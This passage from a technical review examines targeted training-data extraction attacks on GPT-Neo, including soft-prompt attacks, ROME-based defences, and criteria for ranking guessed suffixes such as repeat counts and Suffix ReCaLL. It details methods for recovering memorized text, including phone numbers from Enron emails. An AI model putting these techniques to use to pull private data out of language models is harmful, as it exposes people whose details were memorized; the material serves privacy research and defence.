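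| $\theta=1$ | 1.0% | 10.78 |

The strongest setting cut extraction by 97.7% and raised perplexity by 16.9%. For comparison, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on other data, completed 1.9% of the suffixes and had a perplexity of 17.16. The defended GPT-Neo got 12.8% of individual suffix tokens right, against 16.6% for GPT-2. The vector therefore seems to suppress some text that a model could predict without having memorized it.

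The researchers tested the defence only against greedy decoding, not against their own attack. They argued that the attack couldn't be used against a defended model in practice. It requires the model's weights, and anyone who has those can leave out the defensive vector, while a customer with only a text interface can't insert a soft prompt. This is a fair reason, but it doesn't cover attacks that customers could make, such as repeated sampling, which many services allow and which recovers suffixes that greedy decoding misses. The vector also doesn't remove anything from the weights.

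Yang and colleagues tested a defence against soft prompts. They adapted ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that changes a model's weights to alter its response to a particular input, to make the first token of each memorized suffix less likely. On 1,000 test passages, the share of suffixes recovered in full fell from 63.9% to zero for CoSPED and from 61.2% to zero for ETHICIST. CoSPED still got the first five tokens right for 1.6% of the passages, which is the figure given in the paper's abstract. The edits slightly reduced the model's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 27.7% to 26.0%.

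However, an exact-match test is a poor way to evaluate this defence, because blocking the first token always counts as a failed extraction, even if the model still has the other 49 memorized. An attacker could try several possible first tokens and let the model continue from each, or train new vectors on the edited model. The defender also has to know which passages to protect.

### Revealing text or teaching it

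Researchers usually attribute the gain from a soft prompt to memorized text that simpler attacks missed. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes Wang and colleagues' results as evidence of the value of such prompts in "uncovering latent memorized content". But the vectors may instead supply part of the answer, having learned it from thousands of similar passages.

Vectors can carry text. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a separate vector for each text until a frozen model could correctly reproduce at least 99% of the text's tokens. With Pythia 1.4B, one vector was enough for 160 tokens from books in the Pile, 192 tokens of fan fiction published after the model's release, and even 139 tokens of randomly chosen words. The model did not do clearly better on text it might have seen in training.

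Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* that soft prompts can give misleading evidence of memorization. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget certain data, and auditors had used soft prompts to check whether the data was gone. Chen and colleagues trained vectors to elicit facts about fictitious writers from three kinds of Llama 2 model: one that had never seen the facts, one that had learned them, and several that had learned and then supposedly forgotten them. They needed about three vectors per answer for each kind. With ten vectors, they could also elicit more than 400 random characters, which no model could have memorized.

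In these experiments, the researchers trained the vectors on the same text they wanted the model to produce. An attacker in the contest doesn't have that text and has to use the same 100 vectors, trained beforehand, for 1,000 prefixes whose suffixes were not used in training. The tests on held-out passages therefore rule out the simplest form of teaching, in which the attacker stores each answer in the vectors and reads it back.

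The vectors may store wording common to the practice and test passages, since a random split can put versions of the same licence in both sets. If each vector could hold about 158 tokens beyond what the model predicts unaided, as Kuratov and colleagues measured for Pythia 1.4B, 100 vectors could hold nearly 16,000. That is far less than the 700,000 suffix tokens in the practice set, but enough for the full text of several common licences. The comparison is rough because reciting one text from the start is easier than finding the right text for a given prefix.

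Training may also fit the vectors to general features of the benchmark. For example, they could make the model more likely to continue a passage as copied boilerplate, with the original line breaks, than to write something new. The words would still come from the model's weights, so the extraction would be genuine, but the gain might not carry over to targets unlike the practice passages, such as private letters or medical notes.

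The content of a suffix can help distinguish between these explanations. If a suffix contains a phone number that appears in none of the practice passages, the vectors can't have supplied it. The email signature that Zhang and colleagues extracted may be an example, though they don't report whether the model would have produced it without the soft prompt. Counting only names, numbers and other details missing from the practice set would better measure what the attack reveals.

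Research on the limits of soft prompts partly supports the usual interpretation that they draw out information the model already has. According to *Skill Neologisms* (2026), training a soft prompt for a new task can succeed only if the task is not too different from those in the model's original training. But *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that soft prompts can strongly steer even untrained networks. A better result with a soft prompt therefore does not prove that the model already had the information.

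A more direct test would be to train the same attack on a model that had never seen the Pile. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a similar control to find out what a trained prompt learns by itself. It trained prompts for language tasks on a GPT-2 with random weights, and these did little better than always guessing the most common answer. The original GPT-2 would be a natural choice for the contest passages. If a soft prompt trained on the 14,000 practice passages raised its exact-match rate from 1.9% to about 11%, what the prompt learned in training could account for the entire 9.3-point gain on GPT-Neo. If the rate stayed near 2%, the gain would almost certainly come from GPT-Neo's memory. Ozdayi and colleagues tested GPT-2 only without a soft prompt.

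Cooper and colleagues would instead keep the same model and also run the attack on licences, emails and code written after the Pile was assembled. They would count only the attack's success on training text beyond its success on this newer text. In their own example, a method that searches for a short text prompt to elicit a chosen quotation made Llama 2 13B produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It also made the model produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. The optimized prompts often contained words from the quotation. A soft prompt fixed in advance can't give away words from a suffix it wasn't trained on, but it could still make similar text easier to predict. New licences would need careful checking, since many copy old wording that was in the training data.

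Wang and colleagues' tests on program code provide a little indirect evidence that soft prompts favor copying over general prediction. They used StarCoderBase, a family of code models, with files drawn at random from its training data instead of passages selected for being memorized. A fixed soft prompt raised the 3-billion-parameter model's exact-match rate from 7.1% to 8.1%, but the share of individual tokens it predicted correctly fell from 25.4% to 24.9%. Both should have risen if the prompt had simply made the model better at predicting code, though the differences are too small to settle the matter.

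Such controls matter more for the generator than for a fixed prompt, because the generator is a neural network that reads the prefix and could learn to complete common passages itself. On GPT-Neo 125M, a fixed soft prompt raised the exact-match rate from 18.9% to 23.9%, while the generator raised it to 42.1%. Either this smallest model had memorized far more than earlier attacks found, or the generator supplied some of the text.

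## Ranking the guesses

An attacker with many candidate suffixes for each prefix must choose one per prefix, then rank the chosen guesses by confidence. No published criterion chooses candidates much better than the model's own loss. Loss is less useful for ranking the guesses, and better criteria have raised the contest score by about six percentage points without changing which suffixes the model generates.

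### Loss within a prefix and across prefixes

All candidates for a prefix follow the same 50 tokens, so any difference in loss comes from the suffixes. If the model has memorized the true suffix, it should assign that suffix a higher likelihood than the alternatives. Comparing losses across prefixes is less fair because some text is easy to predict whether or not the guess is right. Zhang and colleagues point out that common words and phrases raise a suffix's likelihood, so two correct suffixes can have very different losses.

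Suppose an attacker has two candidates for each of two prefixes, one from a software licence and one from an email signature:

| Prefix | Candidate | Loss | Probability of the whole suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | wrong line break | 0.05 | 8.2% |
| Licence | true suffix | 0.06 | 5.0% |
| Email signature | true suffix | 0.14 | 0.09% |
| Email signature | wrong phone number | 0.30 | 0.00003% |

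An attacker who chooses and ranks guesses by loss submits the wrong licence text and the right signature, and ranks the licence first. The signature should rank first because it is the safer guess. The true signature is about 3,000 times as likely as its rival, while the two licence versions are almost equally likely.

The Delft team ranked the 100 candidates for each prefix by loss and found that the right suffix, when present, usually had the lowest loss. On the team's 1,000 test passages, the candidates included the right suffix for 669 prefixes, and it ranked first for 498 of them, or 74%. In ETHICIST, coverage was about 69%, and choosing by perplexity gave the right suffix for 62.3% of prefixes, or about 90% of those where it was among the candidates. The Delft team probably sampled more randomly, which would have produced more right suffixes to which the model assigns fairly low probability.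 These add to the coverage but rarely have the lowest loss.

Ordering the guesses by loss works less well. Without a soft prompt, Zhang and colleagues got 513 of 1,000 suffixes right by choosing the candidate with the lowest perplexity, but when the guesses were ranked by loss, only 322 of the correct ones came before the 100th error. A random order would have put about 105 before that point, and a perfect order all 513. Ranking by loss alone is therefore much better than chance, but it still left 191 correct suffixes after the 100th error.

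### Correcting for predictable text

Several criteria are meant to correct for this by comparing the perplexity with another measure of how predictable the text is. Zhang and colleagues tested three that Carlini and colleagues had used on GPT-2. In the formulas, $P$ is GPT-Neo's perplexity, $P'$ is the perplexity of a second model, and $\text{zlib}(s)$ is the length of the suffix after compression. The attacker prefers the suffix with the highest score.

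| Criterion | Score for suffix $s$ after prefix $p$ | Exact-match rate | Recall at 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | $1/P(s\mid p)$ | 51.3% | 32.2% |
| Second model | $P'(s\mid p)/P(s\mid p)$ | 51.9% | 37.4% |
| Lower case | $P(\text{lower}(s)\mid p)/P(s\mid p)$ | 51.5% | 32.5% |
| Zlib | $\text{zlib}(s)/P(s\mid p)$ | 49.7% | 25.6% |

If a second model also has a low loss on a suffix, GPT-Neo's low loss is weak evidence that the guess is right. Suppose the second model's loss is 0.15 on the licence text and 2.00 on the signature, compared with GPT-Neo's 0.05 and 0.14. Dividing the second model's perplexity by GPT-Neo's gives $e^{0.15-0.05}=1.1$ for the licence and $e^{2.00-0.14}=6.4$ for the signature, so the signature moves to first place. In the test, ranking by this ratio added only six right answers in total but 52 before the 100th error.

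Zhang and colleagues write that the second model could be a smaller one trained on the same data, which Google Research didn't allow, or one trained on different data. They don't name the model they used, so it's unclear whether an entrant could have achieved the 37.4% within the rules.

The lower-case criterion compares the perplexity of the suffix with that of the same text in lower case. A model that has memorized a passage should assign it a much lower probability when the capitals are wrong. The comparison made almost no difference here. It can't help with text that has no capitals, because the two perplexities are the same. For a warranty disclaimer written entirely in capitals, the lower-case version is very different text, so the ratio is probably high even if the guess is slightly wrong.

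The zlib ratio worked well in the GPT-2 attack, where the model generated text freely and often repeated itself. Repetitive text has a low loss but also compresses well, so the ratio ranked it lower. The contest passages contain less repetitive text, and the zlib ratio reduced the score from 32.2% to 25.6%.

The exact formula probably made this worse. Suppose one suffix has a loss of 0.05 and compresses to 90 bytes, and another has a loss of 0.30 and compresses to 130 bytes. Their perplexities are 1.05 and 1.35, so dividing compressed length by perplexity gives scores of 86 and 96, and the much less likely suffix ranks first because it is longer. Al Sahili and colleagues instead divided the log-likelihood by the compressed length. This would rank the first suffix higher, and in their tests it performed almost as well as likelihood alone.

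### Rewarding confident tokens

*Bag of Tricks* tested more criteria on the suffixes from its 37.0% baseline. The right-hand column shows the paper's $M_R$ converted to the number of correct suffixes before the 100th error.

| Criterion | Exact-match rate | Correct before the 100th error |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 37.0% | 326 |
| Perplexity divided by zlib length | 37.1% | 317 |
| Perplexity multiplied by zlib length | 37.1% | 322 |
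| Leaving out surprising tokens | 37.1% | 308 |
| Product of token scores ("cumprod") | 36.6% | 66 |
| Bonus for confident tokens | 40.6% | 341 |

Only the bonus for confident tokens clearly helped. With it, a suffix's score is its perplexity minus 0.1 for every token with a probability above 0.9, and the lowest score is best. The paper also mentions a minimum gap between the chosen token and the others, but gives no value for it.

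The bonus can outweigh the perplexity. For example, one suffix might have 48 tokens at a probability of 0.99 and two at 0.05, while another has 40 at 0.99 and ten at 0.60. Their perplexities are 1.14 and 1.12, so the second would rank higher on perplexity alone. Subtracting bonuses of 4.8 and 4.0 gives scores of −3.66 and −2.88, so the first ranks higher. The attacker mostly counts confident tokens and uses perplexity to break ties. This favors a suffix that the model predicts confidently except at one or two points, such as a licence with an unusual company name.

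The gain of 3.6 points has not recurred with better generation methods. When Yu and colleagues combined the bonus with context windows, the exact-match rate was 46.8%, compared with 47.4% for weighted context windows alone. Al Sahili and colleagues used a slightly different version of the bonus on 20 candidates per prefix and got 50.4%, compared with 50.8% for ranking by likelihood.

Yu and colleagues left out surprising tokens for a similar reason. Human writing contains occasional unlikely words, so they ignored tokens whose probabilities were more than three standard deviations from the average. This hardly changed the exact-match rate but worsened the ranking, probably because an improbable token often marks where a wrong guess departs from the original, and ignoring it discards the best evidence of the mistake.

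The result for "cumprod" looks like an error. The paper describes it as the probability of the whole suffix, which ranks suffixes of equal length in the same order as perplexity, so it can't reduce the correct answers from 326 to 66. The printed formula, however, multiplies the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. A token with a probability near 1 has a logarithm near zero, so one such token could dominate the product.

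### The Delft team's classifier

The Delft team trained a classifier to estimate whether each guess was right. The team first generated 100 candidates for each of the 15,000 practice prefixes and kept only the one with the lowest loss. It then trained the classifier on the first 14,000 guesses and tested it on the last 1,000. The classifier received four kinds of information:

- the text of the prefix;
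- the text of the guessed suffix;
- the number of different suffixes among the 100 candidates;
- the model's loss on the guess.

The team sorted the guesses by the classifier's estimated probability that each was right. For classifiers that give only a yes or no, the team removed the guesses marked "no" and sorted the rest by loss.

Classifiers need text as numbers, and the team tried two standard ways to convert it. TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in the passage and rare elsewhere, produced 28,182 numbers per passage. Sentence-Transformers, a neural network trained to represent meaning, produced 768. The team also used AutoSklearn, a program that tries many classifiers and settings and combines the best. After ten minutes of training, it produced a combination of gradient-boosting models, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones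 before.

| Text features | Classifier | Precision | Recall at 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSklearn's own | AutoSklearn | 84.1% | 40.5% |
| TF-IDF | Logistic regression | 80.8% | 39.7% |
| Sentence-Transformers | AutoSklearn | 80.7% | 39.7% |
| TF-IDF | Gradient boosting | 76.6% | 36.5% |
| Sentence-Transformers | Gradient boosting | 77.6% | 35.9% |
| TF-IDF | Support vector machine | 63.9% | 27.9% |
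| | Baseline attack | | 30.1% |

The best classifier ordered the guesses so that 405 correct suffixes came before the 100th error, compared with 301 for the baseline. Logistic regression, a much simpler method that took three seconds to train, reached 397. Half of the 14 classifiers in the paper did worse than the baseline.

The team measured each feature's importance by shuffling its values among the passages and checking how much the classifier's performance fell. Loss was by far the most important feature, the text had limited importance, and the number of different suffixes hardly mattered. But loss alone can't explain the improvement, because a classifier that always rated a lower loss as better would produce the same order as sorting by loss. That order gave 322 correct answers out of a possible 513 in Zhang and colleagues' test, while the Delft classifier found 405 out of a possible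 498. The passages were different, but the gap is too large to be chance. The other features must have helped the classifier adjust for the type of text.

Al Sahili and colleagues provide some support for this. They trained a classifier to judge guesses from their words, with no information from GPT-Neo. Given one right and one wrong guess, it rated the right one higher 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some kinds of text are therefore easier to extract than others, and a classifier can learn which. This classifier learned from practice passages very similar to the test passages, and it might be less useful on other text.

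The Delft team lost 171 correct suffixes by keeping only the lowest-loss candidate, compared with 93 lost in the ordering. The team still found that the filter improved the attack, because without it the classifier would have had to judge 100 candidates per prefix, at least 99 of them wrong or duplicates.

### Counting how often a suffix comes up

An attacker who samples 100 times from the same prefix will often get the same suffix more than once. Zhang and colleagues used these repeats to calculate a confidence score. If candidate $s_i$ comes up $r_i$ times and has a loss of $L_i$, its score is

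$$C(s_i)=\frac{r_i\,e^{-50L_i}}{\sum_j r_j\,e^{-50L_j}}$$

The factor $e^{-50L_i}$ is the model's probability for the 50-token suffix. The attacker multiplies it by the repeat count, then divides by the sum of these products over all distinct candidates for that prefix. The scores for one prefix therefore add up to 1. The attacker submits the candidate with the highest score and uses that score to rank the guesses across prefixes.

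Dividing by the total corrects for predictable text. In the earlier example, if each candidate came up equally often, the wrong licence would score 0.62 and the right signature more than 0.999, so the signature would rank first even though its probability is only about a ninetieth of the licence's.

The paper illustrates the score with a prefix from an online shop's terms of sale. The true suffix names the city whose courts will hear disputes. The most likely wrong suffix repeats the jurisdiction clause.

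| | True suffix | Wrong suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1412 | 0.1399 |
| Probability, $e^{-50L}$ | 0.000859 | 0.000916 |
| Times generated in 100 attempts | 74 | 8 |
| Repeats × probability | 0.0636 | 0.0073 |
| Share of the two products | 0.90 | 0.10 |

An attacker using loss alone would narrowly choose the wrong suffix, but also counting repeats leads to the right one. The published scores are 0.892 and 0.103, slightly lower than these shares because the other 18 attempts produced other candidates.

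### Why repeats tell the attacker more than loss

With plain sampling, the repeat count would add nothing. The model would generate each suffix in proportion to its probability, so the count would be a rough estimate of that probability, which the attacker already has. Each suffix in the example would appear about once in 1,100 attempts, so the attacker would probably see neither.

Zhang and colleagues instead used nucleus sampling at 0.7 with a temperature of 0.8. With these settings, the program always picks a token that has a probability of 0.88, so the token no longer reduces the chance of generating the suffix, although it still adds to the loss.

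Suppose a true suffix and a wrong one differ from the first token on. At the first step, the model gives the true token a probability of 0.45, the wrong one 0.10, and nine others 0.05 each. Every later token has a probability of 0.88 in the true suffix and 0.91 in the wrong one. The true suffix has a loss of 0.141 and the wrong one 0.138, so the wrong one looks slightly better. After the temperature change and truncation, however, the 49 later tokens are certain in both suffixes, so only the first step matters. There, the program picks the true token about 82% of the time and the wrong one about 13%. These numbers are invented but close to the published case.

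The repeat count depends mainly on the few steps where more than one token is plausible, while the loss also includes small amounts from all the steps where the next token is nearly certain. Counting repeats therefore helps to rank down wrong suffixes that start with an unlikely token and then continue predictably, for example by repeating an earlier clause.

Hayes and colleagues used token probabilities to calculate the chance that truncated sampling would generate a given suffix. An attacker could do the same for each candidate instead of counting how often it appears in 100 attempts, which would avoid the random error in the count.

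ETHICIST's correct guesses came up an average of 85 times in 100 and had an average confidence score of 0.95. Its wrong guesses came up an average of 30 times in 100 and had an average score of 0.67. The paper presents the score as a calibrated estimate of the probability that a guess is right, but it is too high, averaging about 0.85 over all guesses when only 62.8% were correct.

The scores are too high because the formula divides by the total for only the candidates the attacker generated. For about 31% of prefixes, none of those candidates was right, but their scores still add up to 1. If the model produces the same wrong suffix in all 100 attempts, that suffix gets a score of exactly 1. The contest used only the order of the guesses, so the inflated values themselves did not affect the results, but a real attacker who took a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right would be overconfident.

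### Gains from the repeat-count score

The repeat-count score mostly improves the order of the guesses and has little effect on how many are right. With ETHICIST's full soft prompt, replacing perplexity with this score raised recall at 100 errors from 47.5% to 53.8%, or 63 more suffixes. The exact-match rate rose only from 62.3% to 62.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared three criteria with and without a soft prompt. The soft prompt in this table is the version trained without the smoothing term:

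| Criterion | Exact match, no soft prompt | Recall at 100 errors, no soft prompt | Exact match, soft prompt | Recall at 100 errors, soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 51.3% | 32.2% | 60.8% | 44.6% |
| Second model | 51.9% | 37.4% | 62.4% | 48.7% |
| Repeat-count score | 50.9% | 38.0% | 61.2% | 52.4% |

The second model was slightly better at choosing candidates in both cases. The repeat-count score was better at ordering them, by a clear margin with a soft prompt, and needs no model other than GPT-Neo. The two use different information, so combining them might work better, but the paper doesn't test this.

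The Delft team's finding that the number of different suffixes hardly mattered doesn't contradict these results. That number measures variety among all the candidates, while Zhang and colleagues count how often the submitted suffix came up. The Delft classifier also had the loss as a feature. If a low loss usually goes with little variety, shuffling the variety figures will have little effect, because the classifier can still use the loss.

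### A comparison of eleven criteria

The most systematic test of ranking criteria is a December 2025 study by Al Sahili and colleagues, who examined whether newer membership inference methods improve on likelihood. They tested 11 scores in two tasks, using the candidates from their comparison of six decoding methods. In the first task, they used each score to choose one of the 20 candidates for a prefix. In the second, they took the most likely candidate for every prefix and used each score to separate the right guesses from the wrong ones.

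For the second task they report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random right guess gets a higher score than a random wrong one. They also report how many of the right guesses an attacker can accept while accepting only 5% of the wrong ones. These are the results for the best decoding method, the combined settings from *Bag of Tricks*:

| Score | Exact-match rate | AUROC | Right guesses accepted at 5% of wrong |
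|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 50.8% | 82.6% | 37.2% |
| Min-K% | 51.0% | 83.9% | 38.3% |
| Suffix ReCaLL | 50.9% | 87.9% | 40.9% |
| ReCaLL | 50.8% | 68.8% | 16.5% |
| Con-ReCaLL | 50.4% | 67.6% | 15.9% |
| Confident-token bonus | 50.4% | 82.8% | 36.8% |
| Zlib | 50.1% | 82.2% | 36.6% |
| SURP | 49.1% | 81.7% | 37.4% |
| Likelihood without outliers | 49.0% | 79.6% | 25.6% |
| Min-K%++ | 47.3% | 55.7% | 6.5% |
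| Lower case | 43.7% | 68.7% | 17.0% |

No score beat likelihood at choosing candidates by more than two passages in 1,000. The result was similar on 15,000 passages, where the best score reached 49.2% and likelihood reached 49.0%. It was also similar on seven other models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For GPT-J, the best score reached 70.8% and likelihood reached 70.6%.

Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely 20% of tokens, or ten tokens of a 50-token suffix. It did slightly better than likelihood at both tasks, while leaving out outlier tokens did worse. This fits the idea that the hardest tokens are the most informative. SURP also uses low-probability tokens, but only where the model gave another token a high probability. Min-K%++ adjusts each token's log-probability for the average and spread of log-probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which removed most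 of the score's usefulness here.

The largest improvement was in the second task. Suffix ReCaLL, which the researchers designed for targeted extraction, compares the loss on the suffix without the prefix to the loss with it:

$$\frac{L(s)}{L(s\mid p)}$$

The printed formula has this fraction upside down, but the paper's description and its rule that higher scores are better both require the form given here. If the licence text had a loss of 0.40 without its prefix and 0.05 with it, the ratio would be 8. For a signature with losses of 3.50 and 0.14, it would be 25. GPT-Neo's loss without the prefix shows how predictable the suffix is in general, so the score needs no second model and contest entrants could have used it.

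Of the 1,000 guesses, 508 are right and 492 are wrong. Ranking them with Suffix ReCaLL instead of likelihood gives a modest practical gain. An attacker who accepts about 25 wrong guesses gets 208 right ones with Suffix ReCaLL and 189 with likelihood. Keeping 95% of the right guesses means accepting about 207 wrong ones with Suffix ReCaLL and 257 with likelihood. The contest allowed 100 errors, which falls between these two cases.

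The original ReCaLL puts unrelated text before the whole passage and measures how much the passage's likelihood changes. It did well on a common membership inference test that uses Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's training, where a method can succeed by recognizing newer topics. It did poorly in the contest, which requires distinguishing a true suffix from plausible text generated by the model.

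Al Sahili and colleagues also tried scoring the prefix and suffix together, but the AUROC for likelihood fell from 82.6% to 70.0%. Every prefix is genuine training text, so including its likelihood mainly adds variation between prefixes that is unrelated to whether the guess is right.

Combining the scores worked better than using any single one. The researchers trained AdaBoost, another method that combines many simple classifiers, on 80% of the guesses and tested it on the rest. It reached an AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 87.3% for Suffix ReCaLL and 82.3% for likelihood in the same test. Contest entrants had 15,000 known examples to train such a classifier, but the researchers warn that a real attacker rarely has enough.

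The study's 11 scores didn't include the repeat count or a second model, the criteria that improved the order most in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The study therefore doesn't show how close Suffix ReCaLL comes to the best available ordering.

The study also tested likelihood outside the contest data by fine-tuning two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on Enron emails and then prompting them for phone numbers. With greedy decoding, Llama completed 33.5% of the numbers that appeared once in the training set and 73.6% of those that appeared five times. Qwen completed 44.8% and 94.4%. Training made three passes over the data, so the models saw even the numbers that appeared once three times. Likelihood separated right numbers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 91% for both models. Suffix ReCaLL did better on Qwen (92.7%) but worse on Llama (87.1%).

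### When more correct guesses don't raise the score

An attack can recover many more suffixes without improving its contest score, as when Yu and colleagues replaced random sampling with five beams and $M_R$ stayed near 76%:

| | Right in total | Right before the 100th error | Right after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 370 | 326 | 44 |
| Five beams | 513 | 322 | 191 |

In effect, all of the additional correct answers went to the bottom of the list. When Zhang and colleagues ordered the guesses by perplexity, their sampling attack without a soft prompt gave the same two totals, 513 and 322, on different passages.

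This probably has two causes. First, random sampling already finds the suffixes that the model has memorized best, and these have the lowest losses. The suffixes that only beam search finds contain some less likely tokens, so they rank lower. Second, beam search finds wrong suffixes that have higher likelihoods. If the true suffix isn't the most likely one under the model, a better search will find the one that is, and that wrong guess will rank higher.

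Al Sahili and colleagues' results are consistent with the second explanation. With top-k sampling, the exact-match rate was 46.5%, and likelihood separated right from wrong guesses with an AUROC of 87.0%. With the combined settings, the exact-match rate rose to 50.8% but the AUROC fell to 82.6%, so wrong guesses were harder to tell from right ones by likelihood.

Beam search and sampling also changed places in Zhang and colleagues' tests with a soft prompt:

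| Decoding method | Exact-match rate | Recall at 100 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 58.7% | 47.1% |
| Beam search, 10 beams | 64.5% | 47.9% |
| Top-k sampling, $k=10$ | 62.7% | 50.8% |
| Nucleus sampling, 0.7 | 62.8% | 53.8% |

Beam search recovered 17 more suffixes than nucleus sampling but 59 fewer before the 100th error. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the ranking, since beam search produces no repeat counts. Their other results support this explanation. When they ordered the nucleus samples by perplexity instead of repeat count, recall at 100 errors was 47.5%, almost the same as for beam search. Top-k sampling produces repeats, but it keeps ten tokens at every step, however unlikely some are, so the counts are probably less informative.

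*Bag of Tricks* concludes that generation affects the exact-match rate more than ranking does. Its own experiments support this, since the best ranking criterion, a bonus for confident tokens, added 3.6 points and five beams added 14.3. But on the contest score, which counts correct suffixes before the 100th error, the bonus gained about 15 suffixes and the five beams lost about four.

Generation can still improve the contest score if it changes the model's probabilities instead of only searching them more thoroughly. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a soft prompt raised recall at 100 errors from 32.2% to 44.6% with the guesses still ranked by perplexity. This 12.4-point gain exceeded the 9.5-point gain in the exact-match rate. Switching to the repeat-count score then added 7.8 points to recall but only 0.4 points to the exact-match rate.

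An attacker might combine the benefits of both decoding methods by taking the guesses from beam search and ranking them by how often a separate sampling run produces the same suffix. Zhang and colleagues don't report trying this. It would take more computing time, though they found that ten samples per prefix gave most of the benefit.

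## How hard targeted extraction proved to be

The better published attacks recover 45% to 65% of the contest suffixes from GPT-Neo 1.3B, and 32% to 54% before the 100th wrong guess. The results depend heavily on what the attacker has besides the prefix.

| Attack | Exact-match rate | Recall at 100 errors | Test passages | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding (Ozdayi and colleagues) | 45.0% | not reported | five random sets of 1,000 | the model's text output |
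| Context windows, weighted (Yu and colleagues) | 47.4% | 34.6% | own set of 1,000 | token probabilities |
| Five beams (Yu and colleagues) | 51.3% | 32.2% | same set | token probabilities |
| Sampling, ranked by perplexity (Zhang and colleagues) | 51.3% | 32.2% | random set of 1,000 | token probabilities |
| Sampling, ranked by repeat count (Zhang and colleagues) | 50.9% | 38.0% | same set | token probabilities |
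| Sampling and classifier (Delft team) | 49.8% | 40.5% | last 1,000 practice passages | token probabilities, 14,000 training pairs |
| Soft prompt, greedy (Ozdayi and colleagues) | 54.3% | not reported | five random sets of 1,000 | weights, 14,000 training pairs |
| Soft prompt, 20 beams (Ozdayi and colleagues) | 61.4% | not reported | five random sets of 1,000 | weights, 14,000 training pairs |
| ETHICIST, sampling (Zhang and colleagues) | 62.8% | 53.8% | random set of 1,000 | weights, 14,000 training pairs |
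| ETHICIST, beam search (Zhang and colleagues) | 64.5% | 47.9% | same set | weights, 14,000 training pairs |

The contest-style scores for Yu and colleagues are conversions of their $M_R$ figures, and none of the scores in the table is official.

Rows from the same paper use the same passages, so they can be compared directly. Between papers, chance alone can produce a gap of about four percentage points in the exact-match rate, so the results near 50% from three different groups are effectively the same. ETHICIST's 13-point lead over the Delft team on the contest score is too large to be chance, but ETHICIST also used the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues scored 38.0% without a soft prompt or any training pairs, close to the Delft team's 40.5%.

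An attacker who sees only the model's text output can recover about 45% of the suffixes. One who also sees token probabilities can recover about 51%, and one who has the weights and training pairs can recover between 61% and 65%. The later soft-prompt attacks by Wang and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues also recover at most about 65%.

### A ceiling near 69%

Zhang and colleagues and the Delft team each generated 100 candidates per prefix, and in both cases the right suffix was among them for about 69% of prefixes. On the Delft team's full test set, the figure was 66.9%.

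The two attacks reached this level in different ways. ETHICIST combined a soft prompt with cautious sampling, which concentrated its 100 attempts on a few likely suffixes. The right suffix had the highest confidence score for 63% of prefixes and was in the top three for 68%. Choosing the right suffix every time it was generated would have added only about six points. It could have added 17 points for the Delft team, which had no soft prompt and probably sampled more randomly.

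The agreement between the two figures is therefore probably a coincidence, and 69% is unlikely to be a limit of the model. A soft prompt makes the right tokens more likely, while looser sampling reaches tokens that are still unlikely, so an attack that used both might recover more suffixes. Neither paper reports such an attack. The organizers' selection rule also means the missing suffixes are in the weights in some form.

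### How guesses go wrong

Yu and colleagues describe two ways that guesses fail. Either one wrong token throws off the rest of the guess, or the model makes an isolated error and recovers. A blog's Creative Commons notice is an example of the first. The model correctly writes that readers may not use the work for commercial purposes, but then adds that commercial use requires the copyright holder's written consent, where the original continues with the "Share Alike" condition. The added sentence is typical of licences, and once the model has started it, nothing in the context leads back to the original.

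An isolated error may be just a word on the wrong line. In a warranty disclaimer framed by slashes, for example, the model puts "GOODS" at the end of one line instead of at the start of the next, where the original has it.

The paper doesn't count how often each type occurs, but its averages suggest that derailment is more common. With five beams, the guesses had 15.5 wrong tokens on average, counting the correct guesses as zero. Since 48.7% of the guesses were wrong, the wrong ones averaged about 32 wrong tokens out of 50. A guess with 32 wrong tokens must have gone wrong by the 19th token.

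This calculation may overstate the damage because the paper compares tokens position by position. If the model inserts an extra line break near the start and then reproduces the original perfectly, almost every later token counts as wrong because it is one place off.

### Whether near matches should count

Edit distance handles such shifts better. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, so a suffix with one extra line break would be only about two edits from the original. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* uses this measure to estimate how often a model produces any suffix within a few edits of the true one.

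In the paper's example, Meta's Llama 1 13B continues a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Sampling produces the exact suffix 14.3% of the time, but greedy decoding produces a slightly different text, which fails the usual test. Counting that text and one other near match as successes raises the chance of success to 35.8%.

The total probability that a model generates a passage exactly or nearly is hard to calculate because there are so many near matches. For a 50-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000, more than $10^{12}$ sequences differ from the suffix in at most two tokens. The researchers therefore use beam search to find the most likely ones and add up their probabilities, which gives a lower bound with about as much computation as generating 20 samples. When near matches are included, OLMo 2 32B reproduces 2.57% of passages from Wikipedia articles with a probability of at least 0.1%,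 compared with 1.42% for exact matches alone.

Exact matching undercounts memorized licences and novels, where a misplaced line break hardly matters. For personal details, though, a near match can be worthless, because an attacker looking for a date or phone number needs the exact text. Hayes and colleagues give an example in which Pythia 12B completes a Wikipedia article about a Japanese handball player. Greedy decoding reproduces the wording and layout but gives the year of the player's Olympics as 1984 instead of 1988. The two texts differ by only 10% in edit distance, but the difference includes the main fact in the passage. Sampling produces the exact text about once in 11 attempts.

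### Prefix length, suffix length and model size

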